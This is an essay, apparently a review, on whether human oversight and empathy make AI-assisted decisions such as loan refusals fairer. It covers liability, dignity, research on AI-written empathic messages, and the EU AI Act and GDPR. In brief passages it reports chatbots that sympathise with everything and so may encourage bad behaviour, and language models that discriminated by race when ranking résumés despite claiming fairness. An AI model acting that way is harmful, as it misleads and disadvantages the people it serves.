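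These requirements resemble causal power and epistemic access. They don't include good records, because a record may prove that the officer had control without giving her that control. For example, a log showing that she opened the file for eleven seconds could be evidence against her or against the manager who set her quota.

Silva Urdaneta adds two limits. First, careless oversight creates liability only if it caused the loss, and a careful officer might also have refused the loan. When this is uncertain, courts can sometimes compensate the applicant for a lost chance. If proper review would have given her a 40% chance of a loan worth €10,000 to her, a court might award €4,000. Second, if the officer had no control, liability does not automatically pass to the bank or the provider. The court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, such as the data, the workload or the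 rules on overrides.

When several parties contributed to a harm, it may be impossible to prove which one caused it. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from a 2006 British case about workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there. A court might similarly divide the cost of a wrongful loan refusal between the bank and the AI provider according to how much each had raised the risk. This would be harder, because judges can measure asbestos exposure in years but have no obvious unit for the effect of a badly chosen data set or an impossible quota.

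### Accountability at the level of the organisation

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. A bank would then be responsible for its lending decisions whether or not an officer had signed them.

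The applicant could then complain to the bank without first working out whether the officer, the analyst or the software was at fault. This would also be fairer to the officer, since the bank chose the system, set her workload and decided when she could override the system. To avoid the problem of many hands, the bank would still need named managers with the authority to change the system and a duty to explain it.

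The bank could still discipline an officer who had time to read her files but signed them without reading them. But it should first check that she had the time. If she had two minutes for each file, her replacement will too, and will probably make the same mistakes.

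## What would empathy add to a decision?

An officer with two minutes for each file will learn little about the people in them. If she had half an hour to talk to an applicant, she might find out why he missed three payments, and the story might upset her. Arguments for empathy in decisions do not always make clear whether learning the reason or being upset by it is supposed to help.

### Empathy, compassion and mercy

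Psychologists disagree about what empathy is. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, found 43 distinct definitions. Some cover only cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, and others only affective empathy, which is feeling it too. People can have one without much of the other. Autistic people often appear to have trouble with cognitive empathy but share feelings about as much as anyone else, while psychopaths understand other people's feelings but share them less.

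Cuff and colleagues include both in their definition. Someone who empathises feels an emotion similar to the one she perceives or imagines in another person, understands that emotion, and knows it did not start with her.

Suppose the applicant missed his payments while nursing his dying father, and is afraid of losing his home if the bank refuses him. If the loan officer understands how frightened he is, she has cognitive empathy. If she also feels some of his fear, she has affective empathy. Feeling sorry for him is sympathy, which psychologists describe as "feeling for" someone instead of "feeling as" they do. Compassion is similar to sympathy and includes a desire to help.

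A lender who empathises with an applicant may still refuse the loan. Cuff and colleagues leave helpful behaviour out of their definition of empathy because people sometimes empathise and do nothing, and because people can also use their understanding of someone's feelings to do harm. A psychopath can use that understanding to manipulate a victim, and a lender could use an applicant's fear to sell him a ruinous loan.

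Mercy is a way of treating someone, regardless of one's feelings. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, distinguishes mercy from justice, which concerns what people deserve. Mercy is undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

By that standard, a lot of what people call mercy is justice. *Mercy*, a philosophy paper, gives the example of a non-violent drug offender named Jones, whose sentence President Obama cut in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served. Obama thought that offenders like her deserved less severe punishment. If he was right, he gave Jones what justice required. Similarly, a bank is being fair when it overlooks payments that an applicant missed through no fault of his own. It would be showing mercy if it forgave a debt that he could easily have paid but didn't.

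### How empathy could lead to a fairer decision

The argument that Corrêa and colleagues make from empathy to fairness is instrumental. Their example of the failing student breaks down into four steps:

1. The teacher understands the student well enough to suspect that he is not just lazy.
2. She talks to him and learns something that his marks do not show, such as that he looks after his siblings every evening.
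3. She uses her discretion to extend his deadlines or find him a tutor.
4. His results then reflect his ability better than they did before, which is fairer.

Noticing that a student may be struggling takes some empathy, though software could help by flagging anyone whose marks suddenly drop. Getting the student to explain the drop honestly is harder. A boy who is ashamed of his home life may say he couldn't be bothered to do the work, and a teacher who understands why he might say so will ask again.

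The second step needs information, which a school can collect in other ways. It could ask every student on a form whether they care for a relative, which would reach students whose teachers never thought to ask. But a form covers only what the school anticipated, and a student with an undiagnosed learning disability would have nothing to report on it. He probably needs a screening test more than he needs an empathetic teacher.

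The third step depends on authority. If the exam board allows no extensions, the teacher can understand the student and still be unable to give him more time. If she does have discretion, empathy may give her a motive to use it. Cuff and colleagues cite evidence that empathy leads people to help by making them feel sympathy, so concern for the student may be enough, even if she doesn't share his misery.

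To reach a fairer result, she also has to judge how much allowance to make. Imagining his evenings may help her decide whether he needs an extra week or a different kind of assessment. But if she raises his marks out of pity, they will no longer reflect his ability, and his classmates will have good reason to complain.

The bereaved employee's case requires less empathy than the student's. A personnel system could record a death in the family and suspend the employee's targets for a month without anyone feeling anything. But two people who have each lost a father may be affected very differently, so a month may be too long for one and far too short for the other. A manager who talked to both might do better.

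Organisations can therefore build a good deal of empathy into their rules. Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, wants public agencies to do this without filling the law with exceptions or emotions. She defines empathy as the ability to relate to others and see a situation from several perspectives. She would have agencies forgive some good-faith mistakes and give vulnerable people a second chance to exercise their rights. An agency could, for example, let everyone who fills in a form wrongly correct it within a month, and a computer could apply that rule.

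Language models further weaken the case for a human, because software can now consider facts that don't fit into a database. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service analyse transcripts of unemployment hearings and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each claim. If a claimant explained at her hearing that she had left her job to look after a sick child, her explanation would be in the transcript the system analysed.

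A transcript contains only what somebody thought to ask and what the claimant was willing to say. A language model could ask the questions too, but people might not confide in it, and whether its responses count as empathy is disputed. The instrumental argument depends less on that dispute than on whether people are better than software at drawing out the relevant facts and giving them the right weight, which may change.

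Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, sees potential for AI to tailor public assistance to people's particular needs. Coglianese (2021) thinks responsible automation can advance good government but worries that an automated state will lack human empathy. He admits that bureaucracies staffed by people can also be "cold and sterile".

Explanations of an AI system's output may distract overseers who do have discretion from using it well. Corrêa and colleagues warn that people tend to treat an explanation as general evidence that the system is competent, without engaging with the explanation's content. At the bank, an explanation could accurately list the applicant's debts and missed payments in order of importance and still give the officer no reason to ask about his father.

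### Individual justice

Better data would not answer every argument for human judgement. Binns distinguishes individual justice, the ideal of judging each case on its own merits, from consistency and non-discrimination. A bank that applied one well-tested formula to everybody might be consistent and avoid discrimination without ever judging a case on its own merits.

Writing from the applicant's perspective in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka says that she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She argues that statistical systems would judge her by her postcode or by what her parents did.

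But human decision-makers generalise too. A loan officer has learned from hundreds of earlier borrowers. If she believes that a man who fell behind on his payments while nursing his father will now keep up with them, she is relying on what people in that position usually do.

The law can also require people to generalise. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (Van Grunsven, 2026) describes the US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which took away most of federal judges' discretion. Some liberal legislators supported it, hoping to make sentencing less arbitrary. The resulting sentencing grid was so mechanical that officials wrote a computer program to apply it, and critics complained that judges had become "sentencing machines". Defendants received less individual justice than before, even though they still had a human judge.

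One reply is that a person can notice when a generalisation does not fit the case in front of her. This does make people more flexible than a formula with a fixed list of variables, but a language model that reads the applicant's whole letter isn't limited to a fixed list either.

A better reply is that generalising from the past helps with some decisions but not others. The bank has to generalise to predict whether the applicant will repay. Susienka goes too far when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If nine in ten borrowers with similar debts default, the bank has good reason to worry about this one. But whether he was at fault for the payments he missed depends on what he did and why, not on the default rate in his postcode.

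Individual justice is therefore most convincing for decisions about what someone deserves, such as a criminal sentence or a penalty for missed work. It is less convincing for a loan decision, which mostly involves predicting whether the borrower will repay, although the bank may also have to decide whether to hold the missed payments against him.

Whether only a human can judge fault is an open question. Susienka cites philosophers who argue that moral judgement needs capacities such as moral imagination, which they think machines cannot have even in principle. Their view is much more disputed than the claim that scoring systems generalise.

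Binns also points out that an organisation may apply human judgement unevenly. Suppose the bank lets its system approve applicants with the highest scores and refuse those with the lowest, and sends only the rest to an officer. This uses her time efficiently, but an applicant one point below her range gets no individual consideration, even though the score may reflect his circumstances least well.

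### Decision-makers who could be judged in turn

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, seek a lasting reason for human judgement. They accept that people can currently catch some disastrous errors that machines miss, but expect this argument to "wear thin" as technology improves. They instead propose role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy those who make decisions should themselves be subject to the effects of such decisions.

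Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone of theft knows that a jury could one day try her for the same crime. This knowledge gives her a sense of "there but for the grace of god" and makes the verdict an act of self-rule by people who live under the same law. A machine has no liberty to lose, so they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

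The principle concerns equal standing more than empathy. A juror who feels nothing for the defendant still meets it, because she could be in his place whether or not she imagines herself there. Someone the law exempted from punishment would not meet it, however sympathetic they were.

The principle may not extend far beyond juries. The loan officer roughly satisfies it, since she may need a mortgage herself one day. But an immigration official who is a citizen cannot be deported. Read strictly, the principle counts against him as much as against a machine, yet few people would conclude that only non-citizens should be allowed to decide deportation cases.

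Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects more generally that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the point is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would never accept for themselves, it might be enough for legislators to set the limits on sentences, provided the legislators were subject to the AI judges too.

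In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that AI judges could not provide mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. A judge who could imagine standing in the dock may spare a defendant a punishment he deserves.

A computer could shorten one prison sentence in a hundred at random, and those prisoners would go home as early as if a judge had pitied them, but nobody would have chosen to spare them. If mercy includes that choice, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right that a random program cannot show it. They still have to explain why the choice is worth having when the prisoner gets the same result without it. They could answer that it expresses a relationship between equals, which brings the argument back to equal standing.

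People also disagree about whether courts should show mercy at all. *Mercy in Context*, an article in a law review's symposium on mercy, quotes the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality". It also names several defenders of mercy, including Martha Nussbaum. The issue hardly arises at a bank, because lending people money they cannot repay seldom helps them.

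### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka's own argument concerns dignity. Even if an AI system always reached the same conclusions as human experts, she thinks something would be missing if it sentenced a person to life in prison or denied him a life-saving treatment. In her view, the person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for his particular life, takes responsibility for the decision, and tells him. She calls this bearing the moral weight.

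Susienka's argument draws on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. It applies most strongly where a relationship already exists, such as between a doctor and a patient or a judge and a defendant. A court that sent everyone to the same unbiased AI judge would treat them all alike, but in her view it would not recognise any of them. Having someone answer for mistakes would not be enough either, because people still need recognition when the decision is correct.

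This conflicts with the proposal that an officer review a case only when the applicant asks. Such a reviewer can give the applicant reasons afterwards, but Susienka wants a person to make the original decision. She allows that person to use AI. A doctor could bear the weight of the decision after considering a system's recommendation and coming to endorse it for this patient, but not after merely passing it on.

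Susienka believes that decision-makers also lose something when they hand decisions to machines. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a particular person repeatedly faces the question of whether the law is right. Without such decisions to make, judges and citizens may stop asking that question and stop feeling responsible for their society. Van Grunsven adds that a court's moral views shift over time because human judges change their minds and retire, while a system trained on old rulings tends to carry the old views forward. These worries are reasonable, but they are partly predictions about how people will behave, and human judges have also enforced cruel laws for generations with little sign of discomfort.

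A practical objection is that many human reviewers never meet the person concerned and barely read the file. According to AUSPUBLAW, Nevada hoped to cut the time for a ruling on a benefit claim from three hours to five minutes, with at least one human referee reviewing each recommendation. It is hard to see how a referee could appreciate in that time what the benefit meant to the claimant's life.

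Susienka and van Grunsven largely accept this. Susienka doubts that the power to override a system is enough to protect dignity, because reviewers are under pressure to conform and are distant from the people affected. Van Grunsven uses the legal scholar Andrea Roth's term "false humanization" for the mistaken belief that any human involvement makes a process safe. The dignity argument therefore counts against reviewers who approve decisions automatically almost as much as it counts against full automation. An organisation that cites dignity to justify keeping a reviewer has to give that reviewer time to think about the person affected.

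A referee may not have to meet a claimant to feel empathy for them. Van Grunsven values face-to-face encounters because they can lead a judge to set the law's abstract categories aside for a moment and see a particular person, though she accepts that what judges see is often biased. But Cuff and colleagues note that people can feel empathy for an absent person based on someone else's account, and even for characters in novels. A referee who read a transcript carefully might come to understand the claimant well. Cuff and colleagues also list mental load as an influence on empathy, so the referee's lack of time is probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of a meeting.

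Susienka treats dignity as one consideration among others. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that members of groups that have faced bias may prefer an AI judge. She thinks the public should choose which decisions require a human, and expects these to concern people's liberty, health and relationships, which would exclude most loan refusals.

### A conscientious judge who feels nothing

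We can see which of these arguments are about empathy by imagining a judge who has no affective empathy. She takes her duty seriously, reads every document and hears the defendant out. She understands what prison would do to him and his children, but it doesn't move her.

| Argument | Does this judge satisfy it? | What the argument is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy leads to fairer results | Yes, if she understands people well enough to draw out the facts and weigh them | Empathy, but chiefly the cognitive kind |
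| Individual justice | Yes, if she decides his case on its merits | Respect for him as an individual |
| Role-reversibility | Yes, if she is subject to the same law | Equal standing |
| Mercy | She can choose to be merciful, but has less to prompt her | Partly compassion, partly equal standing |
| Dignity | Mostly | Respect, with some need for feeling |

Dignity is the hardest case. Susienka writes that making a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold", and would therefore find this judge lacking. Yet the judge treats the defendant as a moral equal and accepts responsibility for what she does to him, which is most of what recognition respect requires. Many defendants would prefer her to a judge who felt compassion for them but had not read the file. Feeling may matter here mainly as a sign that someone has understood how serious the decision is.

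## Does empathy require a human, and does it make decisions fairer?

Many people receive sympathetic messages from chatbots that, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing. Psychologists have compared these messages with human ones, and the chatbots' messages have mostly done better.

### Replies to people in distress

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants in all. They wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, five happy and five painful, and collected written replies from people and from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In the first experiment, 54 participants read one human and one AI reply to each account, without knowing which was which, and rated how compassionate each reply was. The AI replies averaged 4.08 on a five-point scale and the human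 replies 3.50, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers had used only the best five of ten human writers.

In the third experiment, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. The 247 participants preferred the AI reply 74% of the time when they did not know the source, and 62% of the time when they did. But the volunteers had trained to talk to callers by telephone, and here they had to write a single message to a fictional person. The selected amateurs' messages seemed just as compassionate as the volunteers'. Much of a good volunteer's skill may lie in listening and knowing what to ask next, which this task did not allow.

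Studies of messages to patients have had similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024, and 13 of them favoured the chatbot. The average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. However, the raters were never the patients who had asked the questions. Four of the studies also took their material from Reddit, where doctors answering strangers in their spare time are probably less attentive than they would be with their own patients.

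People in distress might judge a reply differently from observers. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and choose a human or AI reply to each. They chose a human 58% of the time. Most then received one reply of each kind. They rated the AI replies slightly more empathetic and felt slightly more heard when reading them, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The comparison is not quite even, because each person received an AI reply only about a situation for which they had chosen AI.

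The size of the AI's lead also depended on the quality of the human replies. In one of Wenger and colleagues' earlier experiments, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and the AI replies scored about 0.8 points higher. In another, which used replies from the crisis-line volunteers and selected amateurs, the difference was only about 0.2 points.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, also found that AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did. Outside raters found that the AI system kept to emotional support, while people tended to offer practical suggestions. An applicant refused a loan may get more from a blunt bank officer who tells him which debt to pay off first than from a well-written message of sympathy.

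Psychologist Mark Thornton, interviewed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, compares AI empathy to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is usually more accurate than any one guess. A language model learns from vast numbers of human messages, and combining them smooths out individual mistakes. If he is right, the good ratings show that people collectively know how to comfort each other and that software can reproduce that knowledge.

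Most of these experiments used older versions of ChatGPT, so their results may understate how well AI can now write such messages.

### What changes when people know the source

Yin and colleagues also varied who they told recipients had written the message, regardless of who actually had. People who believed it came from AI felt less heard. According to USC (2024), the researchers' university, the benefit of the AI system's wording and the harm from labelling it as AI-written roughly cancelled out.

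*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge a reply differently when they believe a human wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional experience and received an AI-generated reply, which the researchers attributed to either a human or AI. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive. In one of the studies, with about 800 people, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation, according to *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student project. Participants also thought less of a reply labelled as human if they suspected that AI had helped to write it.

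In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that people rated medical advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when its label named AI, rather than a human, as the author. Advice labelled as the work of a human and AI together was rated no more empathic than advice attributed to AI alone. An officer who lets AI draft her letters may also seem less empathic.

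The human or AI label seems to matter more for some kinds of empathy than for others. In a study described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin and colleagues had the AI system emphasise understanding, shared feeling or care. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people about the same three qualities in advice to a friend facing a break-up. They used 50 pieces of advice written by people and 50 by GPT-4, and varied the label independently of the true author.

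| Kind of empathy | AI-written compared with human-written advice (Festor and colleagues) | Effect of an AI label (Festor and colleagues) | Effect of an AI label (Rubin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | AI rated higher | None that was statistically significant | Almost none |
| Shared feeling | No clear difference | Lower ratings, in one experiment of two | Lower ratings |
| Care | AI rated higher | None that was statistically significant | Lower ratings |

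Festor and colleagues' first experiment, with 641 participants, found no significant effect of the label. This may be because the label was easy to miss, since the researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the original participants for not remembering what they had been told about the author. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, the label appeared on every page, and participants rated advice labelled "AI" lower for overall quality, at 3.60 out of 5 compared with 3.91. But advice written by GPT-4 still did better than advice written by people, whichever label it carried.

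The two teams disagree about care, possibly because Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice meant for somebody else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had just described their own experiences. Whether the writer really cares may matter more to the person with the problem. If so, Rubin and colleagues' results would be a better guide to how a refused applicant would react.

When Rubin and colleagues offered participants a choice between an immediate AI response and a later human one, many chose to wait. Some chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, without replying. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years. It is hard to believe that so many would really wait that long, but the preference for a human fits what Wenger and colleagues found.

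### Does empathy have to cost something?

Anat Perry, a psychologist and one of Rubin's co-authors, argued in 2023 that AI could never convey the essence of human empathy. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) sets out her two reasons. First, someone who learns that AI wrote a message can no longer believe that anyone shares their pain. Second, human empathy takes time and emotional effort, both of which are limited, so offering it to someone shows that they matter. An AI system can produce the same words for everyone without that effort.

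In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry adds that people can use the empathy they receive to predict whether someone will help them later. A friend who sits up with you all night will probably also help you next month. A message that took no effort to produce is much weaker evidence of future help.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether AI can have empathy and asks instead whether its messages do people good. It notes that human empathisers get tired and tend to avoid strangers, while ChatGPT did neither when the researchers tried it out. It also warns that people who get used to unlimited sympathy from a chatbot may lose patience with friends who have less to give, and that a chatbot that sympathises with everything may encourage someone to behave badly.

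Tagesson and Stenseke object that Perry makes the value of empathy depend too much on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. They add that attitudes to AI can change and cite an experiment in which people found an AI system more empathetic after the researchers told them it had a caring motive.

Wenger and colleagues tested the claim about effort and found that people felt more heard when they thought more effort had gone into a reply. In two of the experiments, this link was clearly stronger for human replies. These results support Perry, but participants also thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, so people do not automatically see more effort in a human reply. Participants may have answered as if the AI system were a person, or they may just have responded to a longer and more careful message.

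The two sides now largely agree on the facts. Perry and Inzlicht co-wrote *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, with Ong and Goldenberg. It concludes that people rate AI's language as more empathic, rate it lower when they think it came from AI, and still tend to prefer human empathy. The two sides still disagree about how much it matters that nobody is behind the words.

Empathy probably matters less from a loan officer than from a friend. The applicant does not expect her to sit up with him at night, and he knows the bank pays her to deal with him. Perry's point about future commitment therefore hardly applies, although it might apply to a family doctor or a caseworker who will see the same person for years. The officer's effort could still show the applicant that somebody considered his case properly, but a letter explaining how his father's illness affected the decision would show this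 more directly than sympathy.

### Comfort is not fairness

None of these experiments tested whether empathy makes decisions fairer. Participants rated messages, and nobody got or lost a loan, a benefit or a job as a result. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, a kind letter doesn't make the refusal fair. The letter might even make matters worse by discouraging the applicant from complaining.

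Paul Bloom, a psychologist who co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, has long argued that feeling other people's pain can make human decisions less fair. In his book *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares empathy to a spotlight. People feel most for those who are close to them or resemble them, and more for one identifiable person than for a thousand in a table of statistics. A caseworker who shares the distress of the claimant in her office may therefore give him hardship money that someone she has never met needs more.

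Inzlicht and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and others that shows how this can happen. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment to make her life more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About three-quarters of the participants asked to imagine Sheri's feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

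The participants had heard only from Sheri. If they had heard from all the children, they might have felt as much for the others, and being the one named child would have helped Sheri less. A bank or an agency could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same chance to speak. But that would not stop an officer from feeling more for applicants who remind her of herself. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, people often empathise more readily with members of their own ethnic, racial or religious group. This could help explain some of the biased overrides by human reviewers.

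One reply to Bloom is that an officer can understand an applicant's situation without sharing his feelings. Bloom would mostly agree, since he recommends "rational compassion", a concern for people's welfare guided by reasoning about what would help. But Batson's participants were asked only to imagine how Sheri felt, not to share her feelings, and most of them then gave her an unfair advantage. People may find it hard to understand someone's situation without sharing their feelings.

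An organisation could separate listening from deciding. One officer would talk to the applicant and write down the relevant facts, and a second, who had not met him, would decide by the same standard as for everybody else. The second officer would miss some information, such as how sure the first was that the applicant was telling the truth. The applicant might also dislike being judged by someone who had never spoken to him.

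Another reply is that people can learn to extend their empathy more widely. Tagesson and Stenseke describe an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug a member of another group. This suggests that partiality is not fixed. However, hugging someone takes nothing from anyone else, so the experiment does not show that such training would make people fairer when helping one person disadvantages others, as when moving one child up a waiting list moves others down.

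The evidence that AI avoids this problem is limited. Inzlicht and colleagues informally tested an early version of ChatGPT with prompts based on classic experiments. It expressed empathy equally for different groups and refused to favour the person it was sympathising with, citing fairness. But a model's statement that it would treat everyone equally is weak evidence of how it would rank real applicants. Wilson and colleagues found language models that preferred candidates of one race when ranking résumés.

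### Do people think human decisions are fairer?

People often consider human decisions fairer than algorithmic ones, but it depends on the decision. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They thought the two were equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but considered the algorithm less fair at hiring people and evaluating their performance, which they thought needed human skills.

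*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found a similar gap for courts. In two experiments, ordinary people thought it less fair for an AI judge to decide a case than for a human judge to do so. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or when its decision was easier to interpret. The belief that human judges would be more accurate and thorough seemed to explain the preference for them better than doubts about whether a machine could treat people with dignity. If so, the preference may weaken as people see AI systems become more accurate.

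An explanation may help less when a system simply attaches it to a decision. Binns et al. (2018), in *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'*, ran three experiments on whether people saw automated decisions as just. Participants objected that such decisions were arbitrary, treated people as instances of a generalisation, or were an affront to their dignity. The style of explanation made a difference mainly when the same people saw several styles and could compare them. A loan applicant normally sees only one, so a bank's choice of style might not make applicants feel any better about being refused.

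All these studies measured perceived fairness, which is how fair people think a decision or the process behind it is. People are not very good at telling whether a decision is actually fair. Even the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment thought the biased AI system was as fair as the other one. An applicant has less to go on than they did because he sees only his own result. He may prefer a friendly officer to a scoring system without knowing that she approves more loans for people from her own part of town.

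Perceived fairness still matters because people are more willing to accept a court's ruling, even one that goes against them, if they think the procedure was fair. But an organisation can make its decisions seem fairer without improving them, for example by interviewing every refused applicant and then ignoring what they say. A bank could test whether its interviews improve its decisions by recording each decision before and after the interview. It could then check how often the decision changed, for which applicants, and whether those who got a loan as a result repaid it.

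## Which of these reasons do laws rely on?

Laws that require human oversight rely mainly on the expectation that a person will catch errors and prevent harm. Several also let people explain their situation or challenge a decision, which supports moral responsibility and gives the reviewer a chance to empathise. The European, British and Californian rules do not require a reviewer to empathise with the person affected, and they place the legal duties on the reviewer's organisation rather than on the reviewer.

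### The AI Act: oversight as a way to reduce risk

The European Commission's *Article 14* states that oversight under the AI Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use a high-risk system as intended, or misuse it in ways the provider could have foreseen. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider is therefore supposed to deal with a scoring system's bias first, and the loan officer with any that remains.

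This is an instrumental reason. The only bias that Article 14 names is automation bias, a fault of the overseer rather than the system. But non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, so Corrêa and colleagues infer that the overseer is also meant to counteract discrimination. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, supports this inference. It explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the decision unfairly disadvantaged someone. It also lists credit scoring that could deny people a loan as a high-risk use.

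Fundamental rights also include human dignity, so a lawyer could argue that a bank violates an applicant's dignity by leaving his case entirely to a machine, even if the refusal is correct. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims but are not binding, lend this argument some support. Recital 27 connects human oversight with dignity and personal autonomy. According to Recital 61, AI may support judges, but the final decision in court must remain a human activity, and this is not conditional on judges being more accurate. Recital 61 is the closest the Act comes to a non-instrumental reason for oversight, but it concerns courts rather than banks.

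Fairness itself gets little attention in the Act. Corrêa and colleagues counted five mentions of it in the 144 pages and found no definition in the binding part.

The Act also has a commercial purpose. Its first article, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lists improving the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI as aims alongside protection from harm. Because lawmakers wanted organisations to adopt AI, Green's worry that a human reviewer makes a flawed system easier to adopt is relevant to the Act.

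### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
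- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act does not require the loan officer to use these abilities on any particular file. It also does not generally require a human in the loop, and Article 14 would allow the officer to be on the loop instead.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must each confirm it separately. If each of them wrongly confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in 25. In practice their mistakes are probably related, because a stranger who looks very similar to the suspect may fool them both. The requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match can do a lot of harm in those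 areas.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank, as the deployer, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions resemble those Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility, since authority gives the officer causal power and competence helps her know when to use it. The Act makes it fairer to hold her responsible, although it does not state that she should be.

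Other duties in Article 26 help to hold the organisation to account. The bank must monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to believe that using it as instructed creates a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules it already has under financial services law. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86, applicants who believe a decision has harmed their fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This comes close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability, but the duty to explain falls on the bank, and the person who gives the explanation need not have made or reviewed the decision.

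Banks do not have to do any of this yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that this delayed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

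### The GDPR: a right to human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects, focuses on the person affected. Recital 71 gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has a right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

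These rights support responsibility and empathy more directly than Article 14 of the AI Act does. The right to contest a refusal lets an applicant demand that somebody defend it, and the right to express his point of view lets him explain, for example, that he missed three payments while nursing his father. The GDPR addresses bias less through the human reviewer than through suitable statistical procedures and technical and organisational measures, which Recital 71 says organisations should use to reduce errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

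The word "solely" leaves the loophole that Green found in many policies. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the guidelines treat human involvement as meaningful if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, it may be a "token gesture". An officer whose overrides never took effect would fail this test.

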